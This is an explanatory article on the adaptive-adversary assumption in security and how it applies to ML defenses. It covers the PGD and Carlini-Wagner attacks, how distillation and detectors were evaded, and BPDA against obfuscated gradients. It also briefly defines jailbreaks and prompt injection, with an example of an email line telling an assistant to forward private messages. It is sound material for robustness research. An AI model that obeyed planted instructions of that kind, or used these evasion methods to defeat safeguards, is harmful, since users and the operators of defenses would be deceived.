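# The adaptive-adversary assumption from computer security and its record on machine learning defenses

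## What security engineers assume about attackers, and how it applies to neural networks

The adaptive-adversary assumption is a rule from computer security that a defense is only as good as its performance against an attacker who knows how it works and acts after its design is settled. Cryptographers have used some version of the rule since the nineteenth century. Machine learning researchers adopted it from them, first for spam filters, later for image classifiers, and most recently for chatbots and other software built on language models. In machine learning, a defense is anything a developer does to keep a model correct or well behaved while someone is trying to make it fail, such as training the model in a special way or filtering its inputs and outputs.

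### From field ciphers to open design

In January 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military field cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without harm. This applied to the tables, code dictionaries and mechanical devices needed to use the system, but not to the key, which is the word or number that two correspondents agree on to set it up for their messages.

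His reason was that if a system needs secrecy and many people hold the secret, any battle in which one of them takes part can expose it, even if no clerk takes a bribe. He would have condemned the code dictionary the French army was then using on that ground alone. He also recalled that during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the French commander Suchet's cipher and used it to help his countrymen retake Mequinenza and Lerida.

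The rule exists because a leaked key is easier to replace than a leaked mechanism. If a key leaks, the correspondents can agree on another one, but if the mechanism leaks, the army has to design a new one, distribute it and teach everybody to use it, and the enemy can read its messages until then. Kerckhoffs was less optimistic about keys than later readers have been. He required that users be able to change them at will, but called this "un avantage trompeur", a deceptive advantage, which nobody should count on through a long campaign.

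In 1949 Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, turned the rule into a mathematical assumption: "the enemy knows the system being used". The enemy knows every transformation the sender might apply to a message and the probability of each key. The only thing missing is which key the sender drew. (The work is older than the paper. Diffie (2015) dates the confidential report behind it to 1945, before Shannon published his general theory of communication.)

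Shannon expected the objection that real codebreakers often do not know what system they face. He replied that the assumption is weaker than it looks. If the enemy cannot tell which of three types of cipher the sender used, one can treat the choice as part of the key and give each type a probability. He also called the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because a designer has to expect the enemy to find the system out eventually.

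The rule was already familiar in computing when Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed it, under the name "open design", as one of eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Levchenko (2017) reproduced the page in *Principles*, a lecture for a computer security course. The page gives three reasons for keeping the design public and the passwords secret: many reviewers can examine the mechanism without endangering it, a skeptical user can check it before relying on it, and nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret. A footnote adds that people used to military security accepted that a mechanism should not depend on the attacker's ignorance, but some would still have hidden the design because doing so makes breaking in harder and especially increases the risk of getting caught.

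Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, applied the principle to neural networks, citing Kerckhoffs. They wrote that a defender should assume the attacker knows exactly how the defense works, even if the attacker cannot see the model. They allowed only small secrets that are easy to replace and that no one can extract by querying the system. The analogy with cryptography is imperfect because many neural-network defenses have no equivalent of a cipher's key. Their training method, filter and parameters are all part of the mechanism, and replacing them after a leak means building and training again.

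### Knowing the defense and moving second

The assumption is that the attacker knows the defense and moves second, choosing an attack after the defender has committed to a defense. Either condition can hold without the other. Someone can read all of a defense's code and then run last year's attack program against it unchanged, without using that knowledge. It is also possible to move second while knowing almost nothing about how the defense works, by sending an input, looking at the result, adjusting the input and trying again.

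In a footnote, Shannon described cipher design as a game in which the designer first chooses a system, and the codebreaker then learns of the choice and picks a method of analysis. The outcome is measured by the average work needed to break a message, so a good designer looks for the system whose easiest break takes the most work. Resistance to the standard methods is not enough to show that a system is secure. Shannon noted that many systems had resisted all the known methods of solution, only for codebreakers to develop new methods that broke them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a paper on defenses of language models, takes its title from the same order of moves.

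A hypothetical example shows how much the order of moves matters. Each entry is the percentage of inputs a classifier still gets right when it uses a given defense against a given attack.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Defense 1 | 90 | 10 |
| Defense 2 | 20 | 80 |

Suppose attack A is the one everybody knows. A defender who tunes to it picks defense 1 and reports 90% accuracy. The attacker then studies defense 1 and switches to attack B, which lowers accuracy to 10%. If the defender had picked defense 2, the attacker would have stayed with A, and accuracy would have been 20%. That is the highest accuracy any choice here can guarantee. But a defender who compared the defenses against A, the only test available beforehand, would have rejected defense 2 for its low score.

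Now reverse the order and let the attacker commit first. If the attacker commits to A, the defender answers with defense 1 and gets 90. If the attacker commits to B, the defender answers with defense 2 and gets 80. The attacker prefers B, and the result is 80. Write $v(d,a)$ for the accuracy of defense $d$ under attack $a$. Then for any table whatever,

$$\max_{d}\,\min_{a}\,v(d,a)\;\le\;\min_{a}\,\max_{d}\,v(d,a).$$

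The left side is the score when the defender moves first (20 here), and the right side is the score when the attacker moves first (80 here). The inequality holds because, for every $d$ and $a$, the lowest entry in row $d$ is at most $v(d,a)$, which is at most the highest entry in column $a$. Every row minimum is therefore at most every column maximum, so the largest row minimum is at most the smallest column maximum.

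A defender who tunes to one fixed attack reports the best score any defense can get against that attack. By the max-min inequality, this score is never lower than the best score a defense can guarantee against all attacks, and it may be far higher. If one attack is the strongest against every possible defense, the two scores are equal for that attack. The order of moves then makes no difference, and the attack is a fair test even if it is older than the defense. Carlini and colleagues say no such attack exists for neural networks, because each attack relies on assumptions about the model it faces, and the best attack on one model can do much worse on another.

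The defender in the example can beat 20 by choosing a defense at random for each input and keeping the choice secret. Using defense 1 with probability 3/7 and defense 2 with probability 4/7 gives an average of 50 against either attack, even if the attacker knows these probabilities. The secret choice serves as a key in Shannon's sense.

### Spam filters and other early classifiers

Machine learning faced such opponents well before deep learning, because spammers rewrite their messages when a filter starts to catch them. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi et al., 2004) modeled this as a game in which the spammer looks for the smallest change that gets a message through, and the filter's designer allows for that response in advance. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) considered an attacker who starts out knowing less, and who sends test messages to see which ones pass until he can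 find a small change that evades the filter. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno et al., 2006) classified the possible attacks, distinguishing attackers who tamper with the training data from those who only probe a finished classifier.

Biggio and colleagues came closest to the later work in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2013). They used a classifier's gradients, which measure how its output changes as each part of the input changes, to alter malicious PDF files so that they evaded a malware detector. They ran the attack with both full and limited knowledge of the detector. The research on neural networks that grew after 2013 could therefore draw on an example from security-minded researchers of an attacker who knew the system and built the attack around it.

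### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. For example, an attacker might alter an indecent image by amounts too small to see until a filter classifies it as harmless. In the usual formal definition, which Carlini and colleagues set out, a changed input $x'$ is an adversarial example if the model misclassifies it and $D(x,x')\le\epsilon$, where $x$ is the original input, $D$ measures the distance between the two, and $\epsilon$ is small. For images, $D$ is often the largest change to any single pixel, written $\ell_\infty$. With pixel values from 0 to 255 and $\epsilon=8$, the attacker may make each pixel at most 8 steps brighter or darker, and a person still sees the same picture.

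The limit $\epsilon$ is one part of a threat model, which states the goals, knowledge and capabilities of the attacker that a defense claims to withstand. One attacker may want any error at all, while another may want only to make a malicious program pass as benign. The attacker's capabilities need a limit because no defense could withstand an attacker who can replace the whole image or flip bits in the model's memory. Without a stated limit, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute. If a defender claims to withstand changes up to size 1.5 on one measure of distance, an attack that uses a different measure may be informative, but it does not break the defense.

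Pixel-by-pixel limits don't represent real criminals well, since criminals rarely care whether a change is invisible. Carlini and colleagues concede this but defend using the limits, arguing that they are precise and that a model that fails under such narrow limits will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too.

There are two standard assumptions about what an attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model and its parameters. A black-box attacker can only query the model, sometimes a limited number of times, and may see either the model's confidence in each answer or only the answer. A defense that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack, but one that withstands every black-box attack may still fail against a white-box attack.

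### How projected gradient descent works

The workhorse among white-box attacks is projected gradient descent, or PGD, in the form that Madry and colleagues gave it in 2017. Training a network means computing its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answer is, and nudging the parameters so that the loss goes down. PGD leaves the parameters alone and nudges the input so that the loss goes up:

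$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x}L(f(x_t),y)\big)\Big).$$

The attack starts from a random point $x_0$ within the allowed distance of the original image. At each step it computes the gradient of the loss $L$, which compares the model's answer $f(x_t)$ with the true label $y$. The sign of the gradient gives the direction in which changing each pixel increases the loss, and the attack moves every pixel a small amount $\alpha$ in that direction. The operation $\Pi_\epsilon$ then clips any pixel that is more than $\epsilon$ from its original value back to that limit. The attack usually repeats this tens or hundreds of times. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes only one such step, and its inventors never meant it as a serious test of robustness.

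Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker attacks each one within the threat model. Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves the stated goal. Suppose a classifier labels 95 of 100 unmodified images correctly, and PGD causes errors on 40 of those 95. Robust accuracy is then 55 percent, and the attack success rate among the 95 images originally classified correctly is about 42 percent.

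The true robust accuracy supposes the best possible attack on every input:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{x':\,D(x,x')\le\epsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x')=y\}\Big].$$

The bracket equals 1 if the model is right everywhere within the allowed distance of $x$, and 0 if it is wrong anywhere. The average over inputs is easy to estimate from a sample, but the minimum is usually hard to estimate because there are far too many permitted changes to search, and random trials hardly help. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests have just under a 0.1 percent chance of revealing the fault, but an attacker who searches for it may find it quickly.

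Robust accuracy measured by running attacks is an upper bound on the true value, because a better attack could lower it. A certified defense provides a lower bound, because it comes with a proof that no attack within the threat model can change the output.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Language models brought two further kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a language model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. A prompt injection is a set of instructions, hidden in material the model reads, that make it act against its user's intent. The user is normally the victim. For example, an attacker might plant a line in an email that tells the reader's AI assistant to forward their private messages.

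Attacks on language models have no natural $\epsilon$, the limit on how much an attacker may change an input. A jailbreak need not resemble any innocent request, so the threat model instead limits which part of the text the attacker controls, how long it may be, and how many tries the attacker gets. Words also can't be changed by small fractions the way pixel values can, so projected gradient descent (PGD) does not carry over directly, and attackers search among wordings instead. Results are usually reported as attack success rates, but success can be harder to judge than with image classifiers, where a wrong label is easy to recognize, because whether a chatbot's answer really gives dangerous help can be a matter of judgment.

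### What the assumption predicts

A static attack predates the defense and is reused against it unchanged. An adaptive attack is designed for a particular, fully specified defense and limited only by the threat model, a definition that a 2018 study of image-classifier defenses formalized. The adaptive-adversary assumption predicts that scores against static attacks overstate a new defense's robustness, and that its measured robustness will fall once a capable person designs an attack for it.

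The inequality gives the general reason, and Carlini and colleagues give another that is specific to neural networks. People developed and tuned existing attacks by trying them on existing defenses, so there is a good chance that these attacks will work badly or fail on a new one. PGD, for example, needs a gradient that points in a useful direction. If a defense spoils the gradient, say by adding a step whose slope is zero almost everywhere, PGD finds nothing even though adversarial examples still exist. Such a defense is said to have obfuscated gradients. An attacker who understands what happened can estimate the slope from the model's answers to queries or use a different loss.

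An attack can fail because the defense is sound, because the attack was the wrong tool, or because the person running it made a mistake, and a table of results doesn't show which. The defense's own designers are poorly placed to judge, because they have spent months trying to make it work and hope the attack will fail. Carlini and colleagues ask them to act as attackers and try as hard as they can to break what they have built, and they consider tests against non-adaptive attacks to be "of very limited utility".

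The prediction gives the direction of the change but little information about its size. A fall from 90 to 85 would fit the inequality as well as a fall from 90 to 10, and a sound defense might show no fall at all.

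## Defensive distillation and ten detectors, 2015 to 2017

In November 2015, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed a way of training image classifiers that seemed to stop attacks almost completely (*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*). On a standard collection of handwritten digits, the method cut the attack success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% and lowered the classifier's accuracy by about one percentage point. Eight months later, two researchers at Berkeley changed the attack slightly and succeeded 96.4% of the time.

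### Training at a high temperature

The last layer of a classifier turns raw scores, called logits, into probabilities. The usual function for this is the softmax. Defensive distillation adds a number $T$ to it, the temperature:

$$F_i(x)=\frac{e^{Z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j(x)/T}}.$$

Here $Z_i(x)$ is the logit for class $i$, and $F_i(x)$ is the probability the network gives that class. A high temperature makes the probabilities more equal, and a low one puts nearly all the probability on the top class.

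Other researchers had invented distillation to compress a large network into a small one. Papernot and colleagues kept the network the same size and used distillation to improve robustness. They trained a first network at a high temperature and recorded the probabilities it gave for every training image. A badly written 7 might get 60% for "7" and 40% for "1". They then trained a second network at the same temperature, using these probabilities instead of the labels, and set the temperature back to 1 after training.

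Defensive distillation was meant to take away the gradients that attackers follow. If the logits stay fixed, raising the temperature $T$ shrinks every derivative of the output with respect to the input. Papernot and colleagues argued that the network's weights would preserve this lower sensitivity after the temperature went back to 1, though they called this an intuition that needed more formal analysis. Their measurements seemed to support it. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, the average gradient was below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of 10,000 test images after distillation at $T=100$, compared with 8 images without distillation.

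They tested the defense with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which some of them had published earlier. It changes a few pixels by a large amount. At each step it picks the pixels that most favor a chosen wrong class, and it fails if changing 112 pixels is not enough. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they tried to turn each of 100 images into each of the nine wrong classes, for 900 attempts per network.

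| Training temperature | Attack success on MNIST (%) | Attack success on CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89 | 87.89 |
| 1 | 91 | 92.78 |
| 5 | 24.67 | 67 |
| 20 | 1.34 | 18.23 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 5.11 |

This was a white-box test, but the attack was static. Papernot and colleagues acknowledged that other existing attacks might do better. They also considered an attacker who knew about the defense, but they did not test one. Instead, they argued that existing attacks were designed to be nearly optimal against any model, so "it is not clear how he could exploit this to adapt its attack". In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defense also withstood the fast gradient sign method, another static attack.

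### Dividing by the temperature

The same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016) showed in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* how an attacker could adapt. The argument for distillation assumed that the logits stay fixed, but a network whose logits are divided by 100 during training learns to make them about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner summed the absolute values of each image's logits and found a mean of 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

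When the temperature returns to 1, the softmax no longer scales down these huge logits. It gives almost all the probability to one class, and its slope is so small that 32-bit arithmetic usually rounds it to zero. An attack that uses the gradient of the probabilities then has no direction to follow, so this is a case of obfuscated gradients.

JSMA, as first published, uses the logits directly and so avoids the rounding problem. It fails instead because it treats all changes in the logits as equally important. Raising a logit from -100 to -90 leaves that class with practically no chance, but the attack may still reject a useful pixel because of it. Distillation makes the logits larger, which makes this mistake much worse.

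Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack by dividing the logits by $T$ before applying the softmax, then following the gradient of the result. They also simplified the rule for choosing pixels. Against a network distilled at $T=100$, their attack reached the chosen wrong class for 96.4% of MNIST images, changing about 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. They warned that this comparison was not entirely fair, because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks, but it showed no benefit from distillation.

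### The Carlini-Wagner attack

A month later they published a more general attack. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looked for the smallest change $\delta$ that makes a network assign an image to a target class $t$. The main version minimizes

$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot f(x+\delta),\qquad f(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t}Z_i(x')-Z_t(x'),\,-\kappa\Big).$$

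The first term is the squared Euclidean distance between the two images, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. The second term stays positive until the target class has the highest logit. With $\kappa=0$, the target logit only has to edge past the others, while a larger $\kappa$ requires it to exceed them by a margin. The constant $c$ sets the weight given to fooling the network relative to staying close to the original image. The attack searches for the smallest $c$ that works, whereas PGD fixes the allowed distance in advance.

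Carlini and Wagner compared seven choices of $f$ and found that the best produced changes about a third the size of those from the worst, which was cross-entropy, the standard training loss and the one earlier papers had suggested most often. Their explanation is that no single value of $c$ suits cross-entropy throughout the attack. Between an image and a nearby adversarial example, the target's logit rises almost in a straight line, while its probability follows an S-shaped curve that starts out flat. On the flat part, the attack makes no progress unless $c$ is enormous. Once the curve steepens, the same $c$ drives the attack toward the target class regardless of how far it gets from the original. In their measurements, the average slope of the cross-entropy objective grew from $2^{-20}$ near the original image to $2^{-1}$ near the adversarial example. An objective based on logits can use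 the same value of $c$ throughout.

Working with logits also gets around distillation, because the gradients vanish only in the softmax. All the earlier attacks Carlini and Wagner tried failed on distilled networks, but their own succeeded on every image under each of three measures of distance. Distillation raised the average distance their attack needed for a randomly chosen target from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. They concluded that distillation added almost no value. That seems a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the distance nearly doubled, but they later found that even changes of 1.1 were invisible on those photographs.

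Carlini and Wagner also repeated Papernot and colleagues' experiment on distillation temperature. JSMA again succeeded less often as the temperature rose, but the size of the change their own attack had to make to an input had almost no correlation with temperature (-0.05). A higher temperature therefore made older attacks fail more often without making the network harder to fool.

Carlini and Wagner also attacked distilled networks without using their gradients. They created adversarial images on an ordinary network, requiring a large margin $\kappa$, and showed them to a distilled one. At $\kappa=40$, nearly all of the images fooled the distilled network too, whereas $\kappa=20$ had been enough for images to transfer between two ordinary networks. The fast gradient sign method still failed on distilled networks after they divided the logits by $T$, and they could not explain why.

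In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), the inventors of the defense accepted that attackers could now evade the original and proposed a variant to fix its weaknesses.

Only the July attack was strictly adaptive, since it used the temperature to undo the effect of distillation. The later one was a better attack that worked on both distilled and ordinary networks. A defender in 2015 could in principle have found either attack.

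### Ten detectors and three attackers

Because classifying adversarial examples correctly was proving so hard, some researchers tried to detect them instead. A detector only has to notice that someone has tampered with an image, so that the system can refuse it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested all ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose them, using up to three attackers for each detector.

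The first attacker doesn't know a detector exists and runs the Carlini-Wagner attack on the classifier. The second knows everything about the detector, including its parameters, and tries to fool it and the classifier together. The third knows what kind of detector it is and how its designers trained it, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data. This attacker trains a copy on other data, attacks the copy, and hopes the resulting adversarial examples also fool the original.

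Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers believed, even against the attacker who was unaware of them. Against the attacker with full knowledge, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. The table gives the main results, with distances shown as averages. Without a detector, the attack needed an average distance of 2.05 on MNIST.

| Detector | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker who knows it |
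|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class (Grosse) | Catches 98.5% on MNIST | Always evaded, distance 2.26 |
| Separate detector network (Gong) | Catches 98% on MNIST | Always evaded, distance 2.31 |
| Detector network on inner layers (Metzen) | Catches 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | Evaded, distance up from 0.169 to 0.227 |
| Principal components of the image (Hendrycks and Gimpel) | Works on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Evaded by leaving the later components alone |
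| Classifier limited to a few components (Bhagoji) | No result given | Easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of inner layers (Li) | First stage catches 62% on MNIST, with 37% false alarms | No further test needed |
| Statistical comparison of sets of images (Grosse) | Finds no difference | No further test needed |
| Density of inner-layer outputs (Feinman) | Works on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Evaded on MNIST, distance 3.81 |
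| Disagreement under random dropout (Feinman) | Catches 75% on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | Evaded 98% of the time, distance 3.68 on MNIST |
| Blurring (Li) | Undoes 80% of weak attacks | Evaded with no extra distance |

Not all of these failures are evidence for the adaptive-adversary assumption. The two detectors that needed no further test failed against an attack that wasn't designed to evade them, so a stronger static attack would have been enough to expose them. The clearest support comes from detectors that did well against an attacker unaware of them but failed against one who knew about them. Blurring, for example, averages each pixel with its neighbors, which disrupts many attacks that weren't designed for it. But mathematically it is another layer at the front of the network, and an attacker who knows about it includes that layer when computing gradients.

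### Fooling the classifier and the detector together

Grosse and colleagues retrained the classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner broke this defense by running their existing attack directly on the retrained network. The attack succeeded 100% of the time, with about 10% more distortion than against an undefended network.

Gong and colleagues had left the classifier alone and trained a second network to separate natural from adversarial images. The attacker then has two networks to satisfy. Carlini and Wagner joined them into a single function with one extra class. Let $Z_F(x)_i$ be the classifier's logits for its $N$ classes, and let $Z_D(x)$ be the detector's logit, which is positive when it judges an image adversarial. Then

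$$G(x)_i=\begin{cases}Z_F(x)_i & i\le N,\\ (Z_D(x)+1)\cdot\max_j Z_F(x)_j & i=N+1.\end{cases}$$

Suppose the classifier's highest logit is 10. If the detector's logit is 0.5, the extra class gets a score of 15, and the combined function $G$ labels the image adversarial. If the detector's logit is -0.5, the extra class gets only 5, and $G$ keeps the classifier's label. (This works as long as the classifier's highest logit is positive.) An image that $G$ assigns to a wrong class among the first $N$ has therefore fooled both networks. Carlini and Wagner replaced $Z$ with $G$ in their attack and otherwise ran it as usual, and it succeeded every time.

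They built the combined function $G$ from logits to keep it mostly linear, so that a single value of $c$ would work throughout the search. Many other versions are just as correct logically, but using the detector's probability instead of its logit, for example, would bring back the problem with $c$, because probabilities flatten out when a network is confident. An obvious loss that ignores this can make the search fail, and the defense then looks much stronger than it is.

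This happened to Carlini and Wagner with the dropout detector of Feinman and colleagues. Dropout switches off a random part of the network. The detector runs the same image through the network about 30 times, with different parts off each time, and flags the image if the answers vary too much. Carlini and Wagner first put this variation into the same kind of combined function, but the detector still caught 60% of their adversarial examples. No value of $c$ worked well because the detector measures variation in probabilities, not logits.

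They then dropped the combined function, held several random versions of the network fixed, and searched for one image that all of them would misclassify in the same way. If every version gives the same answer, there is little variation to detect. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped at the first attempt, which was already adaptive by any ordinary definition, they would have reported that the detector was fairly good.

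The dropout detector was also the only one of the ten that they did not consider completely broken. On CIFAR-10, the attacker had to make changes about five times larger to evade it, though these were still invisible. The detector's randomness probably helped. The attacker knew the method but not which parts of the network would be switched off, so the random choice worked something like a secret key.

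Hiding a detector's parameters helped much less. The attacker with partial knowledge beat the extra-class defense 98% of the time, at an average distance of 5.3, compared with 5.1 for the same procedure on an undefended network.

### Marks left by the attack

Every detector relied on some difference between natural and adversarial images. Carlini and Wagner concluded that these differences were properties of the attacks researchers had used, not of adversarial examples in general. The differences often disappeared when the attack changed. Their copy of the detector by Metzen and colleagues caught 99% of examples from simple attacks but did far worse against the Carlini-Wagner attack. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), Gong and colleagues had also found that a detector trained on changes of one size could miss changes of another, especially smaller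 ones.

The detector by Hendrycks and Gimpel shows how such a mark can come partly from the dataset as well as from the attack. They used principal component analysis, which describes each image as a mix of patterns, ordered from most to least variable across the dataset. Adversarial digits used the last patterns more than natural digits did. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the edges of the images. MNIST centers each digit on a larger blank square, so the border pixels are almost always exactly zero, and typical attacks raise them slightly. An attacker can avoid detection by leaving the border unchanged. CIFAR-10 consists of photographs, which have no such border, and the difference disappeared there.

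The density detector scores how typical an image's inner-layer outputs are for the class the network assigns, and flags atypical images. On CIFAR-10, it scored 80% of adversarial examples as more typical than the originals.

The study's results call for some caution because seven of the ten detectors had no public code, so Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild them. They also found the detector by Metzen and colleagues very difficult to train. Several of their copies did match the high detection rates against simple attacks, which makes it less likely that the detectors failed because they were badly rebuilt. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), Metzen and colleagues froze a finished classifier and trained a small side network on examples from a particular attack. According to the 2019 review, they also trained against examples made to fool the detector itself. Carlini and Wagner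 say they trained their copy in the same way as Gong's, so their result apparently doesn't cover that stronger version.

Most designers did not specify an attacker. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) catalogued fourteen detectors, only three of which had a threat model. It marked thirteen as defeated.

The detectors' failures don't prove that detection is impossible, and Carlini and Wagner claimed only that no property was yet known to distinguish adversarial examples. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) later proved that any detector robust to changes up to size $\epsilon$ can be used to build a classifier that is similarly robust up to $\epsilon/2$. The classifier searches everything within $\epsilon/2$ of a suspicious image for an image that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label. The search will find one because the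 untampered original lies within that distance. Any image it finds is within $\epsilon$ of the original, where a robust detector would have rejected any image with the wrong label.

The search is far too slow to use in practice, but it is useful for checking claims about detectors. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors and found that the results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any researchers had built.

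## Nine defenses from one conference, 2018

By 2018, researchers routinely tested new defenses with multi-step attacks such as PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, and some defenses seemed to withstand them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested all nine defenses in papers accepted to that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly.

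The designers had made a serious effort to test their defenses. Testing took up about half the length of most of the papers, as Athalye and colleagues noted in the slides for a talk on the study.

### The results

Athalye and colleagues ran white-box attacks, but if a defense made random choices, they knew only the probabilities, not the outcomes. They attacked each defense on a dataset for which its designers had claimed robustness. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they attempted the harder task of making the network give a particular wrong answer, chosen at random, for each of 1,000 images.

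| Defense | Dataset | Largest change allowed | Accuracy under attack (%) | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0 | Without adversarial training |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 5 | A detector, not proposed as a defense |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0.005 (average) | 0 | Without adversarial training |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0 | |
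| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 | 0 | Without adversarial training |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 9 | Without adversarial training |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005 (average) | 55 | The idea fails completely, the actual program only partly |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 47 | No obfuscated gradients |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 16 | No obfuscated gradients |

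Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, so 0.031 is about 8 steps out of 255, as in the earlier example. "Average" means the root-mean-square change over all pixels. The rows are hard to compare because their datasets and limits differ.

Four of the defenses were also proposed in combination with adversarial training, which means training a network on adversarial examples. The table shows how those defenses did alone, which could be criticized for leaving the full proposals untested. Athalye and colleagues acknowledged that they usually did not test the combinations. When they did, adding the other defense either did not improve on adversarial training alone or made the results worse.

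They could not lower the accuracy that Madry and colleagues had claimed for adversarial training, which leaves the network's gradients usable. Na and colleagues' claims for the cascade version also held, but these were modest because the team had already tested it with a strong attack. With perturbations held to the same limit of 0.015, ordinary adversarial training kept over 70% accuracy.

### Shattered gradients

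Athalye and colleagues used the term "obfuscated gradients" for cases in which the design of a defense necessarily spoils the gradient, as distinct from cases in which a network learns during training to make its gradients misleading. They found three ways a design can spoil the gradient.

The first is to shatter the gradient, which means that it does not exist or is wrong. This happens when a defense includes a step such as rounding, or when its arithmetic is numerically unstable. Suppose a defense passes an image $x$ through a preprocessing step $g$ and gives the result to an ordinary classifier $f$. By the chain rule, the gradient that an attacker needs is

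$$\nabla_x f(g(x))=J_g(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_u f(u)\Big|_{u=g(x)},$$

where $J_g(x)$ contains the derivative of every output pixel of $g$ with respect to every input pixel. If $g$ rounds the pixels, these derivatives are zero almost everywhere, and so is the product. But a preprocessing step has to leave the image looking much as it did, or the classifier could not recognize it. So $g(x)\approx x$, and the attacker can replace $J_g(x)$ with the derivative of the identity function, which is 1 for each pixel with respect to itself:

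$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\approx\nabla_u f(u)\Big|_{u=g(x)}.$$

In the simplest form of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), the attacker runs the image through the real defense, computes the classifier's gradient at the result, and applies that gradient to the original image. The gradient's direction is slightly wrong, but it is usually good enough over many steps.

Suppose the defense rounds an input of 0.52 to the nearest 0.1, so the classifier receives 0.5. The classifier's score for B is $u-0.55$, where $u$ is the rounded input, so it answers A below 0.55 and B above. Here it answers A. The score has a slope of 1 in $u$, but inputs of 0.51 and 0.53 also round to 0.5, so the rounding has a slope of 0. The true gradient is therefore $1\times 0=0$, and PGD doesn't move the input.

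With BPDA, the attacker treats the slope of the rounding as 1, so the gradient becomes $1\times 1=1$. The attacker then raises the input in steps of 0.01. At 0.53, 0.54 and 0.55 the classifier still receives 0.5 (assuming the defense rounds halves down). At 0.56, after a total change of 0.04, it receives 0.6 and outputs B.

The attacker replaces the rounding when computing the gradient (the backward pass) but keeps it when computing the answer. Suppose the threshold is 0.62. An attacker who removed the rounding from both steps would stop at 0.63 and think the attack had worked, but the real defense rounds 0.63 to 0.6, and the answer is still A. An attacker who kept the rounding when computing the answer would see this and continue to 0.66. Athalye and colleagues found that making the replacement in both steps was useless against one of the nine defenses and many times less effective against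 another.

### Thermometer encoding and the nearest-neighbor detector

Some steps are too far from the identity for this shortcut. For these, the general form of BPDA substitutes a similar smooth function on the backward pass only. Attacking thermometer encoding required this version. The encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Buckman and colleagues designed it to make networks less linear, on the theory that adversarial examples exist because networks are largely linear. In its summary, *Thermometer Encoding* claims state-of-the-art accuracy "under the strongest known white-box attack".

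Buckman and colleagues knew that ordinary gradient attacks could not handle thermometer-encoded inputs, so they wrote one that could. Under their attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50% with thermometer encoding alone and 80% with adversarial training added. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp on the backward pass. This cut accuracy to 0% for the encoding alone and to 30% for the combination, making the combination worse than adversarial training on its own. Their explanation is that Buckman and colleagues had trained the network against their own weaker attack, so it had not learned to resist a stronger one.

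Ma and colleagues had also tried to evade their own method. They measured an image's local intrinsic dimensionality, a number computed from the distances between the network's inner-layer outputs for the image and those for its nearest neighbors in a batch of normal images. Adversarial examples from existing attacks scored higher than normal images, so a detector could pick them out. When Ma and colleagues added a penalty for high scores to the Carlini-Wagner attack, the modified attack never succeeded.

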